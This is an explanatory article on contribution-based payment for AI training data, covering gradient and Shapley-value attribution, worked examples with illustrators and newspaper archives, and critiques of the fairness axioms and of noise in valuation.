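# Paying for AI Training Data by Measured Contribution

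## The proposal and its parts

Contribution-based payment is a proposed way of paying the people and organisations whose data trains artificial intelligence (AI) models. An AI company would set aside a share of its revenue for these contributors and divide it in proportion to how much each one's data measurably affected the model or its outputs. Researchers have developed most of the proposals. According to *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026), similar calls have come from companies that sell attribution technology and from collecting societies, which license works for many rights holders and distribute the income.

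Many contributors now receive nothing, while others receive a fee that a publisher, label or platform negotiated for a whole catalogue. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that flat fees in music ignore how much each recording contributes to a given output and don't change with the AI company's earnings. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) points out that separate negotiations can also leave out independent creators. European Union bodies have considered a statutory licence instead. Payment by volume, at a fixed rate per song or per thousand words, would reach everyone, but a work that had no effect on the model would earn as much as one of the same length that had a large effect.

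### How data shapes a model

A generative model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training data are the texts, images or recordings the company uses to set them. For each example, a computer runs the model and calculates the loss, which measures how far the model's prediction was from the example. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), so its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that followed. The computer then calculates the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would rise for a slight increase in each parameter separately. It moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next examples.

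Developers also calculate the loss on a validation set, which is a group of examples held back from training, to check that the model has learned something general. Post-training is what the company does to the model after the first long training run. It includes fine-tuning, which is more training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and unlearning, which adjusts the parameters in the opposite direction so that the model gets worse at reproducing chosen material.

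All the training examples change the same parameters, and the finished model doesn't record which example caused which change. This is the main difference from streaming. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Spotify can count plays and give each track its percentage of the revenue pool, but nobody plays a training song when a model generates a new one. Measuring influence therefore requires comparing models. The basic quantity is the marginal contribution, which is the change in a model's quality when one contributor's data is added to a given set. It depends on what is already in the set, so a catalogue of Delta blues may add a lot to a model trained on string quartets and very little to one trained on three similar blues catalogues.

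### One payment, step by step

Keating and colleagues describe four parties. The contributor owns a work in the training data, the AI company trains and runs the model, and the user receives an output. A third-party attributor measures which training data influenced that output and assigns the money. Suppose a user pays one dollar for a picture from a model trained on public-domain images and the work of four illustrators. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed method for dividing such a payment. The calculations below apply that method to invented figures.

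Somebody first has to choose a utility function, the rule that puts a number on how good a model trained on a given set of data is. Wang and colleagues ask how likely the model would be to produce the very picture that the user bought, compared with a model that had only public-domain data:

v(S) = log [ p_S(x) / p_∅(x) ]

Here x is the picture and S is a set of contributors. p_S(x) is the probability (for images, a probability density) that a model trained with their data would generate x, and p_∅(x) is that probability for the public-domain model. If the model trained with all four illustrators' data is eight times as likely to produce the picture as the public-domain model, their joint utility is 3 bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

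The choice of function is partly political because different functions could pay different people. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that creators, users and intermediary companies negotiate the criteria for each kind of use. In the arrangement Keating and colleagues study, the attributor alone picks the attribution method.

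The second step divides the 3 bits among the illustrators. Wang and colleagues use the Shapley value, which averages a contributor's marginal contribution over all the orders in which contributors could join. They don't use the simpler leave-one-out score, the utility lost when the company trains without one contributor's data, because it can undervalue similar work. If two illustrators draw almost alike, each one's work makes up for the loss of the other's, so both score near zero, though the model might be much worse without the pair. Suppose the Shapley values are 1.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0 bits.

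Calculating those numbers exactly requires knowing the utility of every combination of contributors, which means training a separate model for each. Four contributors make 16 combinations, counting the empty one, and twenty make more than a million. Wang and colleagues did the calculation for four painters by fine-tuning an image model on different combinations of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. When a picture closely resembled one painter's style, that painter received the highest share. The researchers expect the method to work best with a handful of large owners.

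The third step is estimation, which the attributor needs when there are more contributors. A common shortcut compares gradients from the finished model. If the loss gradients for an illustration and the generated picture point the same way, a training step on the illustration would also make the picture more likely, so the illustration gets a high attribution score. To save more computation, the attributor can score a random sample of sales and scale up the result.

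The fourth step turns shares into money. The AI company keeps part of the dollar for computing and engineering, and Wang and colleagues assume that it will usually decide how much. If it passes on 50 cents, the illustrators get 30, 15, 5 and 0 cents. Wang and colleagues also sketch a way to calculate the company's share, by treating it as another player without whom nobody's data has any value. Contributions can also be negative. In a test with a small language model, training on proceedings of the European Parliament lowered the probability that the model assigned to a medical abstract. The scheme counts negative contributions as zero, so no contributor owes money.

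Other payment rules are possible at this point. A top-k rule gives equal shares to the k training examples with the highest scores for an output. Zhang and colleagues combine a fixed fee with a royalty based on the score. *AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) also counts base models, fine-tuning and prompts as contributions, so a user who wrote a good prompt might have a claim on the money too.

The last part of the proposal is the audit. Contributors cannot easily check a gradient-based score because calculating it requires access to the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that collecting societies or music-technology consortia could check it for them. Keating and colleagues' attributor receives the works from the authors, controls the procedure and examines the same model that produced the output, so the company cannot substitute a different model. However, the company still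 controls post-training, so it can change the model that the attributor measures.

### Contribution, similarity and citation

"Attribution" can mean causal contribution, similarity or citation, and the choice among them can change who gets paid. A work contributed causally to an output if training without that work would have changed the output or made it less likely. A work is similar if it resembles the output, whatever the reason. A citation identifies a source that supports what the output states, even if that source was not in the training data. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the causal kind "contributive" and the supporting kind "corroborative".

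Courts that hear infringement claims look for similarity, but similarity may be a poor measure of contribution. In music, Deng and colleagues found that perceived similarity and causal influence agreed on the most influential training pieces but matched poorly overall. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) review such work in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* and note that some training items that resemble an output even have a negative influence on it.

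There is a similar gap for facts in text. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared a gradient method with BM25, a classical keyword search, using an 8-billion-parameter language model. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a given fact. The gradient method was better at finding passages that raised the model's probability of the right answer when the model trained on them for one more step. Many of those passages never stated the fact and only reinforced a name or a common type of relation. The gap narrowed as models and training sets grew.

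*Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. The researchers removed whole clusters of training images and retrained an image generator. Similarity between an output and the centre of a cluster was among the best predictors of the effect of removing that cluster, so resemblance may be a usable proxy for the contribution of large groups of images. The effect was unstable, though. Retraining from different random starting points gave the same most important cluster only 25% of the time, compared with 8.33% by chance.

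Some tools measure only similarity. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes one that ranks training documents by how closely the model's internal representation of each document matches its representation of an output. The paper explicitly says that the ranking is not a finding of influence, so payments based on it would reward documents for resembling the output.

Even a correct causal score can be awkward to use for payment. Earlier studies had found a few training items that rank near the top for almost every output, and Han and colleagues detected a component common to all outputs in every combination of music model and scoring method they tried. If payments followed these scores, part of each one would go to the same recordings whatever the user asked for. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which offers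 a more efficient scoring method, warns that scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation.

Paying by citation is easier to administer. Many AI systems now search for documents when a user asks a question and write the answer from what they find. *Attribution in the Age of AI* (Hardinges and Bejan, 2026) explains how Claude, Anthropic's AI system, splits the retrieved material into chunks with identifiers and links claims in the answer to the chunks that support them. A company can base payments on that record. Wührl and colleagues report that ProRata, which runs an answer engine for news, advertises a 50% revenue share for its content partners. Training leaves no such record, so a novelist whose books improved a model's prose would earn nothing from citations.

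### From "data as labor" to AI royalties

The idea is older than today's generative models. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, argued in a 2013 book that the culture of free online services left users unpaid for valuable data. Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and their co-authors turned this complaint into an economic programme in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018). They wrote that companies treat data as capital, a by-product of consumption for firms to collect. They argued that if companies treated it as labor, the gains would go to the people who produce it, giving them a reason to produce more and better data.

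Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues had already pointed to influence functions as a way to measure contribution. These use gradients to estimate how a model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. The group was also working at Microsoft on payments based on the marginal value of data. They also thought individual users had little bargaining power and proposed data unions. Lanier and Weyl made their case in *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, a 2018 article in the Harvard Business Review. Campaigners have since adopted their term "data dignity", as in The Ethical Tech Project's *Data Dignity*.

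*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) designs a data marketplace for ordinary prediction problems. In its example, a logistics company wants to forecast demand for its stock, and shops have minute-by-minute counts of foot traffic to sell. The company cannot know in advance whose counts will help, so it bids on accuracy, offering, say, $1,000 for a one per cent improvement in its forecast. The marketplace supplies the data streams that the bid can cover and fits a model to them. It charges only for the improvement, divides the revenue among the shops by marginal contribution and then updates its prices.

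A forecast's error can be measured, but a song made by generative AI has no correct answer to compare it with, so Wang and colleagues turned to probability. Deng and colleagues had proposed royalties for AI music in 2023. The current version of their scheme follows Content ID, the YouTube system that recognises music in other people's videos and passes revenue from those videos to the music's owner. They prefer royalties to one-time licences because royalties let creators' income grow with the platform's.

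By 2026 music lawyers were making the same case. *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026), an essay from the law firm Venable, rejects the one-time buyout as the default for AI music. It argues that attribution need only be fit for purpose, since performance royalties already rely on samples, proxies and negotiated rules.

### Fairness and incentives

Supporters expect these payments to be fair to contributors whose work a company has already used and to give people a good incentive to provide data in the future. For Wang and colleagues, fairness includes equal pay for equal contributions and no pay for data that contributes nothing. Wührl and colleagues warn that creators with no meaningful reason to take part will contribute less, and that the AI industry depends on them in the long run. A scheme can do well on one goal and badly on the other. Royalties to a dead novelist's heirs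 may be fair, but they won't lead to more novels by that author. A bonus for new recordings in a neglected language might improve a model while paying nothing to the people whose songs were already used to train it.

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of a platform that sells the work of two creators alongside AI content trained on that work. If the platform pays nothing for training data, it has to make sure the weaker creator still sells some work, because otherwise she leaves and takes her data with her. If it must share AI revenue with the creators, it can raise the price of their work, let her sales fall to zero and still keep her as a supplier of data. Both creators then earn more than they would without revenue sharing, but consumers are worse off.

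The main version of the model splits the creators' share of AI revenue equally, but Luo and colleagues also tried weighting the split by contribution. When the AI drew equally well on both creators' work, the weaker creator still lost her sales, and more of the AI revenue went to the stronger one. When the AI drew on their work unequally, a displaced creator whose data added little could earn too little to stay on the platform.

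## How the Shapley value divides credit

The four illustrators' shares were Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this way of dividing a gain in *A value for n-person games* (1953). He wanted to calculate what a player can expect from taking part in a game. Game theorists use "game" to mean any situation where the result depends on who works with whom.

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) and *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) brought the idea to training data. Both treat the people who supply the data as the players and the quality of the trained model as the gain to divide. Jia and colleagues took up the problem because they were building a data market with a large US hospital. Analysts would pay to train models on patients' records, and the group needed a way to pass the money back to the patients.

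The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is provably the only rule that satisfies four conditions, called axioms. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) gives this uniqueness as the reason for the value's appeal in policy. A company that pays by Shapley value can cite the axioms to defend its payments, so it matters what they commit the company to.

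### A division among three archives

Suppose A and B own near-identical newspaper archives, and C owns transcripts of court hearings. The company measures utility on a scale where a model trained on none of their data scores 0. A model trained on either archive alone scores 6, and one trained on the transcripts alone scores 4. A and B together still give only 6, because the second archive repeats the first. Either archive combined with the transcripts gives 12, and so do all three together. If the company pays one dollar per point, it has $12 to divide.

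Three contributors can join in six orders. The table shows what each one adds on joining.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Average | 3.33 | 3.33 | 5.33 |

A's archive adds 6 when it comes first, 8 when it follows only the transcripts, and nothing when it comes after B's archive. The averages in the last row are the Shapley values, so A and B get $3.33 each and C gets $5.33.

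Written as a formula for n contributors, the Shapley value of contributor i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other contributors, including the empty set. |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is the utility of a model trained on their data. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For A and the set containing only C, this share is 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6, because only one of the six orders, (C, A, B), has C alone before A.

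A simpler way to apply the same weights is to average what a contributor adds to sets of each size, then take the plain average of those results. A adds 6 to the empty set, an average of 4 to one other contributor (0 to B and 8 to C), and 0 to B and C together. The average of 6, 4 and 0 is 3.33. For C, the figures are 4, 6 and 6, and their average is 5.33.

### What the axioms mean for a payment

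Efficiency requires the payments to add up to the utility of the full set. In every row of the table, the three additions sum to 12, so their averages do too. The company therefore pays out exactly the amount in the pool. Jia and colleagues call this group rationality, reasoning that any rational group would expect to share out everything it had produced.

Under symmetry, two contributors who add the same amount to every set receive the same pay, as A and B do. A famous newspaper therefore receives no more than an unknown one whose archive has the same effect, even if it has better lawyers.

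The third axiom gives nothing to a null player, which is a contributor who adds nothing to any set. B is not a null player even though B adds nothing to a set that contains A, because B's archive is worth 6 on its own.

Additivity matters when a payer uses the same data for more than one purpose. If a company trains a translation tool and a legal search tool on the three archives, it can calculate the payments for each tool separately, and their sum will match a single calculation on the combined utility. Ghorbani and Zou apply the same idea to test examples. If a model's score is the sum of its scores on individual examples, a contributor's value is the sum of the values for those examples. A company that pays for each output needs this property for its monthly statements to match the individual payments.

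Shapley himself used three axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* explains that his efficiency axiom also covered null players. Later writers usually make the null-player condition a separate axiom.

### Why only one rule satisfies all four

The proof starts with a simple kind of game, in which the model earns a bonus only if everyone in a certain group takes part, regardless of who else joins. People outside the group never affect the bonus, so by the null player axiom they get none of it. The members are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal amounts. By efficiency, the amounts add up to the whole bonus. Any rule that satisfies these three axioms must therefore split the bonus equally within the group.

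Any list of utilities can be broken down into such bonuses, some of them negative, in exactly one way. Archives A, B and C have individual bonuses of 6, 6 and 4. A and B together score 6 instead of 12, so that pair has a bonus of −6. A and C together score 12 instead of 10, as do B and C, so each of these pairs has a bonus of 2. These six bonuses add up to 14, but the three archives together score only 12, so the group of three has a bonus of −2.

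By additivity, each person's pay is then the sum of their shares of the separate bonuses. A receives 6 from the bonus for A alone, loses 3 as half of the overlap with B, gains 1 from the pair with C and loses 0.67 as a third of the last bonus, for a total of 3.33. C receives 4 + 1 + 1 − 0.67, or 5.33. This is the only division of the $12 that satisfies all four axioms, and averaging over orders gives the same division.

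Dubey (1975), in *On the Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, gave a simple proof that covers all games, including those where two groups achieve less together than the sum of what they achieve apart. This matters for training data because overlapping archives like A's and B's are common. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms need to hold only for games that can be built by adding and subtracting the original game's subgames, which are versions of it restricted to some of the players. This removes most of the worry that the theorem depends on how a rule would behave in imaginary games that no company will ever face.

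Additivity is probably the hardest axiom to recognise as a principle of fairness, but the result doesn't depend on it. The Shapley value is also the only rule that pays out exactly the pool, treats equal contributors equally and bases each person's pay only on that person's own marginal contributions.

### Leave-one-out and the other semivalues

The two newspaper archives show how much leave-one-out can undervalue similar work. The model still scores 12 if either A or B is removed, but only 6 without C. The leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 6, so half of the $12 goes unpaid, even though removing both archives would lower the model's score by 8 points.

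Leave-one-out can also assign more credit than the data is worth. If an English text and its French translation were worth 12 points together and nothing separately, removing either would lose all 12 points, so each would score 12 and the total would be 24. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, lists leave-one-out among the methods that fall short when data valuation has to be fair.

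The Shapley value resembles a wage set at the worker's marginal product. Shapley (1967) made the comparison himself in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, using a game in which one player owns a cornfield and the others are landless peasants. Under pure competition, each peasant earns what the last worker adds to the harvest. The Shapley value also averages in what a peasant would add to smaller workforces, so it can be higher or lower than that wage, depending on how quickly the returns to labour change.

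Leave-one-out satisfies symmetry, the null player condition and additivity, but not efficiency. Ghorbani and Zou listed only the first three as their conditions for an equitable valuation. They were therefore wrong to write that leave-one-out fails their conditions, and that those conditions determine the Shapley formula up to a constant multiplier.

Semivalues are the rules that satisfy the three conditions but not necessarily efficiency. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) gives their general form. Each semivalue averages what a contributor adds to sets of each size, as in the calculation for A above, and then weights the sizes in its own way. The Shapley value weights all sizes equally, while leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest.

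The Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf devised in the 1960s to study weighted voting, gives every set of other contributors the same weight. It is the average amount a contributor would add if separate coin tosses decided which of the others took part. Middle-sized sets are the most numerous, so they count for more in total. In the example, A adds 6, 0, 8 and 0 to the four possible sets of the others, an average of 3.5. C adds 4, 6, 6 and 6, an average of 5.5.

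Beta Shapley is a family of semivalues with two adjustable parameters. Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value, and raising the first parameter moves weight towards small sets. The table includes results for the three archives under Beta(16,1), one of the versions Kwon and Zou tested.

| Rule | Weight on joining 0, 1 and 2 others | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 5.33 | 12 |
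| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Banzhaf | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.889, 0.105, 0.007 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 4.22 | 15.73 |

Under Beta(16,1), A and B each earn more than C. The overlap between A's and B's archives affects their value only when both are in the set, and sets of that size have little weight. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) points out more generally that a data value always depends on two choices, the utility function and the weighting.

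### Giving up efficiency for stability

Researchers looked beyond the Shapley value because adding one example to an already large set changes a model's score very little, and random variation in training can easily hide the effect. Two models trained on the same data rarely score exactly the same, for instance because they see the examples in a different order. Kwon and Zou demonstrated the problem with 200 training examples, a tenth of which had wrong labels. The mislabelled examples clearly added less than the correct ones in small sets, but the two kinds were hard to tell apart once the sets had more than about 150 members.

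Beta(16,1), which gives more weight to small sets, was better at finding mislabelled examples. Its average F1 score across 15 datasets was 0.458, compared with 0.411 for the Shapley value and 0.178 for leave-one-out. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The Shapley value did slightly better in a different test, which removed the lowest-valued data step by step and retrained the model.

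Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, looked for the semivalue that tolerates the most noise. They defined a safety margin, the smallest total error in the utilities that could reverse the ranking of two clearly different contributors, and proved that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any semivalue. According to their formulas, with 20 contributors the Shapley value's margin is about 13 times that of leave-one-out, and the Banzhaf value's is 512 times. Errors do the most damage in the sets with the most weight, so the safest choice is to weight all sets equally, as the Banzhaf value does.

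The difference was also large in practice. Wang and Jia valued 20 images five times, changing only the random numbers used in training, and compared the resulting rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. Under those conditions, a contributor paid by Shapley value could have gone from the top of the list to the bottom because the company reran the valuation. Averaging over repeated training runs would reduce the noise, but each run requires more computation.

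In Wang and Jia's test of finding mislabelled examples, the Banzhaf value beat the Shapley value on eight of 13 datasets, tied on one and lost on four. Most of these experiments test whether a method ranks data well, which is enough for cleaning a dataset, but a contributor will want to know the amount of the payment. Kwon and Zou call efficiency "not essential" in machine learning because multiplying every value by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. Wang and Jia add that utility often has no direct link to money.

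A payer can rescale the values so that the payments add up to the full amount. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-DataShapley*, propose dividing a pot of money among data providers in proportion to their values. If the company does this with the Banzhaf values, A and B get $3.36 each and C gets $5.28, within five cents of the Shapley payments. Rescaling preserves symmetry and the null player condition and restores efficiency, but the result is not the Shapley value, so by the uniqueness theorem it must violate additivity. Contributors could therefore receive different amounts depending on whether the company settles the accounts for its translation tool and its search tool separately or together. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for stable payments, but the company could no longer rely on the theorem to justify them.

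### When a group would do better on its own

None of the four axioms ensures that contributors do at least as well by staying in the group as by leaving it. A and C together receive $8.67 under the Shapley value, but their data alone would produce a model worth $12, so they would do better without B if they could take their data to another company.

Game theorists study this with the core, which Aumann and Shapley (1970) describe in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV* as the set of outcomes that no coalition of players can improve upon. A division of payments is in the core if every group receives at least as much as its data would be worth on its own. If there were only A and C, the core would contain every division of the $12 that gives A at least $6 and C at least $4, including the Shapley payments of $7 to A and $5 to C.

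Once B joins, the core is empty, because A, B and C could claim $6, $6 and $4 on their own, a total of $16 from a pool of $12. No payment rule can satisfy all these claims, so the instability comes from the overlap, not from a defect in the Shapley value. The claims may have no force, however, because contributors may be unable to withdraw work a company has already used, and those who can may not find another buyer who would pay as much.

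Where a core does exist, it can give nothing to people who have substitutes. Shapley's 1967 paper includes a market for gloves in which a matching pair sells for $1 and a single glove is worthless. Suppose two people own a right glove each and a third owns the only left glove. The core's only outcome gives the whole dollar to the owner of the left glove. If one of the right-glove owners received a cent, the other two could sell a pair without that person and split the extra cent. The Shapley value gives the left-glove owner about 67 cents and the others about 17 cents each. Shapley saw the right-glove owners' shares as credit for the bargaining power they would have if they acted together.

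Aumann and Shapley proved that in certain games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone, the Shapley value is the only outcome in the core. One of their conditions, which the three archives violate, is superadditivity, meaning that merging two separate groups never makes them worse off in total.

### The axioms as a standard of fair pay

The formula uses only marginal contributions, so it leaves out a contributor's need, effort and costs, which are common reasons for paying people. If A spent ten years restoring damaged newspapers and B's archive came from a warehouse clearance, the symmetry axiom still requires the company to pay them equally, as long as their marginal contributions are the same.

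Redundancy makes this worse for people with high costs. A earns $3.33 but would earn $7 if B didn't exist. If there were a hundred near-identical newspaper archives instead of two, together they would earn just over $6, or about six cents each, no matter how much they had cost to create. People who write about common subjects in a widely spoken language are likely to be in this position.

Contribution can also depend on circumstances that have little to do with merit. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient data from 22 UK health centres for predicting colon cancer, and the data from Nottingham had a clearly negative value. They suspected that age was the reason. Older people in the overall population were more likely to be diagnosed, so the model relied heavily on age, but the Nottingham data showed no significant age difference between patients with and without a diagnosis. The Nottingham patients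 had shared the same kind of information as everyone else, yet they would owe money if payments strictly followed the efficiency axiom. A scheme that counts negative values as zero, like the one for the illustrators, violates the axiom in such cases.

The Shapley value doesn't account for whether a contributor consented. Shapley's 1953 paper assumes that games are "cooperative affairs" and that players can transfer utility to one another. A writer whose books a company copied without permission did not agree to cooperate, but the formula gives that writer the same amount as a willing contributor with equally useful books. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that their framework doesn't capture privacy or personal association with data. They also write that they "do not propose that people should be exactly compensated by their value", and see the method as more useful for the insight it gives.

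Additivity also rules out some familiar protections, such as a guaranteed minimum for every contributor, because a minimum for each product adds up to more than one minimum for all the products together. Such a guarantee also breaks the null player axiom if it covers people whose data had no effect. More generally, Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that the axioms secure certain kinds of equity within a given game but "say little about the broader fairness of the valuation process", which includes the choice of utility function.

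Defenders of the Shapley value can accept much of this and still want to use it. A company could address need with a minimum payment, costs with an advance and consent with a licence, then use the Shapley value to divide the money meant to reward contribution. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for music, combining a fixed fee with a royalty. Ghorbani and Zou call their conditions a reasonable starting point and expect some settings to need others. An explicit rule also makes departures from it visible. If a company pays the restorer of the newspapers more than the warehouse buyer, everyone can see that it has chosen to reward effort and can argue about how large that reward should be.

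There is also a good reason to pay less for redundant data. Paying contributors for their costs would reward expensive data that improves nothing, and the company has no reason to pay for the hundredth copy of an archive. Money spent on that copy would have to come from contributors like C, who supply something the model lacks. The Shapley value still pays redundant contributors more than the obvious alternatives would. Leave-one-out pays A and B nothing, and so would a competitive market if both had to sell to the same buyer and neither could hold out for more. Finally, any two contributors affect each other's pay equally. If C left, A's pay would fall by 33 cents, from $3.33 to $3, and if A left, C's would fall by the same amount, from $5.33 to $5.

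If the parties already agree that contribution should decide the payment, the theorem gives them a strong reason to choose the Shapley value over other rules. It cannot show that they should agree to that standard, and a writer who objects to the use of her books at any price has no reason to accept the standard.

### A fixed game

Calculating the Shapley value requires a list of contributors, and the choice of list affects the result. The example left out the company. Suppose the company joins as a fourth player, as in the sketch by Wang, Deng and colleagues. It then has the role of the landlord in Shapley's cornfield, and the same formula gives it $6.83 of the $12. C's payment falls to $2.83, and the newspaper owners, A and B, receive $1.17 each. A and B lose proportionally more than C because a contributor now earns something only by joining after the company, when others are more likely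 to be there already. Both divisions satisfy all four axioms, so the axioms can't be used to choose between the lists.

Data Shapley, the version Ghorbani and Zou introduced, is defined for one particular dataset, which *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* calls a "fundamental limitation." One remedy, the distributional Shapley value, averages over the datasets that the same source might have produced. This accounts for random variation in the data, but not for contributors who choose their data with the payment in mind.

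Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, trace the difficulty to the assumption of a "fixed cooperative game". The Shapley value has its four properties within such a game, where the contributors, what each one supplies and the value of every combination are set before credit is divided. In a real market, contributors may learn the payment rule before deciding what to submit and under how many names.

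## What a contribution is measured against

The Shapley values of the three archives came from a list of utilities, such as 6 for one newspaper archive and 12 for all three archives together. The axioms apply only after somebody has written such a list, and who gets paid depends on the utilities in it.

Suppose a company with a question-answering model splits $10 between Publisher A, which supplied mathematics textbooks, and Publisher C, which supplied medical handbooks. If the company tests the model on mathematics, A earns $9 and C earns $1. If it tests the model on medicine, the amounts are reversed. Because the Shapley value is linear, a weighted mix of the two tests gives the same weighted mix of payments. With 80% mathematics, A earns 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = $7.40 and C earns $2.60. With an even mix, each earns $5. All these divisions satisfy the four axioms.

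A company can measure utility in two main ways. It can measure how good the whole model is, usually by testing it on a validation set, or how much the data helped produce one particular output.

### Value to the whole model

Diehl and Wilson describe a utility function of this kind as a learning algorithm, which turns a set of data into a model, combined with a metric, which turns the model into a number. The metric might be accuracy if the model sorts examples into classes, or the loss on text that the company held back if it is a language model. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* uses reward models, which score answers the way a human judge might, and values nine data sources separately under each reward model. Sun and colleagues consider designing a reasonable utility function for generative AI a significant unsolved challenge.

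Even for simple tasks, several metrics may be equally defensible. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) valued the same training examples twice, once using accuracy and once using the F1 score. They used 100 training and 50 test examples from each classification dataset, then compared the two resulting rankings by Kendall's rank correlation, which is −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. The table gives four of their eight results.

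| Dataset | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

On the Credit data, examples with high Shapley values under accuracy tended to have low values under F1. Banzhaf values were usually more consistent across metrics, though not on the Pol data. On the Titanic data, measurements of what an example adds to a set were most consistent across metrics for middle-sized sets, which count most in the Banzhaf value.

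Tamine and colleagues also offer a check for this problem. They plot each training example as a point whose coordinates are its values under two basic utilities. Any weighted mix of those utilities is a direction on the plot, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. The robustness score is the average angle the direction can turn before a chosen number of pairs swap places, divided by the largest possible average. A score near 1 means the choice of mix hardly affects the ranking. The check needs very little computation once the values are available.

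Analysts also have choices about the learning algorithm. The Shapley value includes what a contributor adds to very small sets, such as three documents, that nobody would use to build a product. Diehl and Wilson give the example of a standard linear regression with 100 variables, which has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records. An analyst could use another method for those small sets or treat them as worthless. One software package for data valuation ignores sets of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the task.

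Diehl and Wilson varied the size below which a set counts as worthless, from zero to a tenth of the dataset. On credit data, the median individual's payment differed between the best and worst cut-offs by about five times the average payment, and for some individuals the difference was up to 15 times. The final model was the same in every case. Changing the score from squared error to its square root also changed payments, even though both scores rank models in the same order. Leave-one-out avoids the problem of small sets, but it has the weakness with similar data described earlier.

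Both groups estimated the value of single examples in fairly small datasets. Payments to publishers with large catalogues might be more stable, but neither group tested this.

A company might also want the values to show which data is worth acquiring. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that choosing data by Shapley value can be no better than choosing at random unless the utility function meets certain conditions. The choice is optimal if utility is a sum of separate scores for the examples, or an increasing function of that sum. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) points out that validation accuracy may not meet such conditions, and splits it into simpler utilities for which the Shapley value behaves better. A company that pays by validation accuracy therefore can't assume it is rewarding the most useful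 data.

### Noise in the validation set

Changing the validation examples can change the values. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) kept the training data and the model fixed and added random noise to the features of the validation examples, as an organisation might do to protect people's privacy. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which here labels a new example according to the five most similar training examples. Its Shapley values are quick to calculate because the classifier needs no training.

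The researchers used artificial data in two overlapping classes, then six real datasets, including speech sounds, newsgroup posts and credit card defaults. As they added noise, the Shapley values moved closer to zero, their average fell and fewer were positive.

To find the cause, Shen and colleagues repeated the calculation with only one or two validation examples. Noise changes which training examples are nearest. When a validation example lies near the boundary between the classes, its neighbours have mixed labels, so positive and negative contributions tend to cancel and the range of values narrows. Away from the boundary, noise mainly reduces the number of training examples with a positive value. That number fell by about 700 with two validation examples away from the boundary, and by roughly 500 and 300 in the two combinations that included a boundary example.

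The effect on pay depends on the payment rule. If every value fell by half, contributors who split a fixed pot in proportion to their values would receive the same as before, while those paid a fixed price per point would earn half as much. Under either rule, a contributor whose value fell below zero would normally get nothing.

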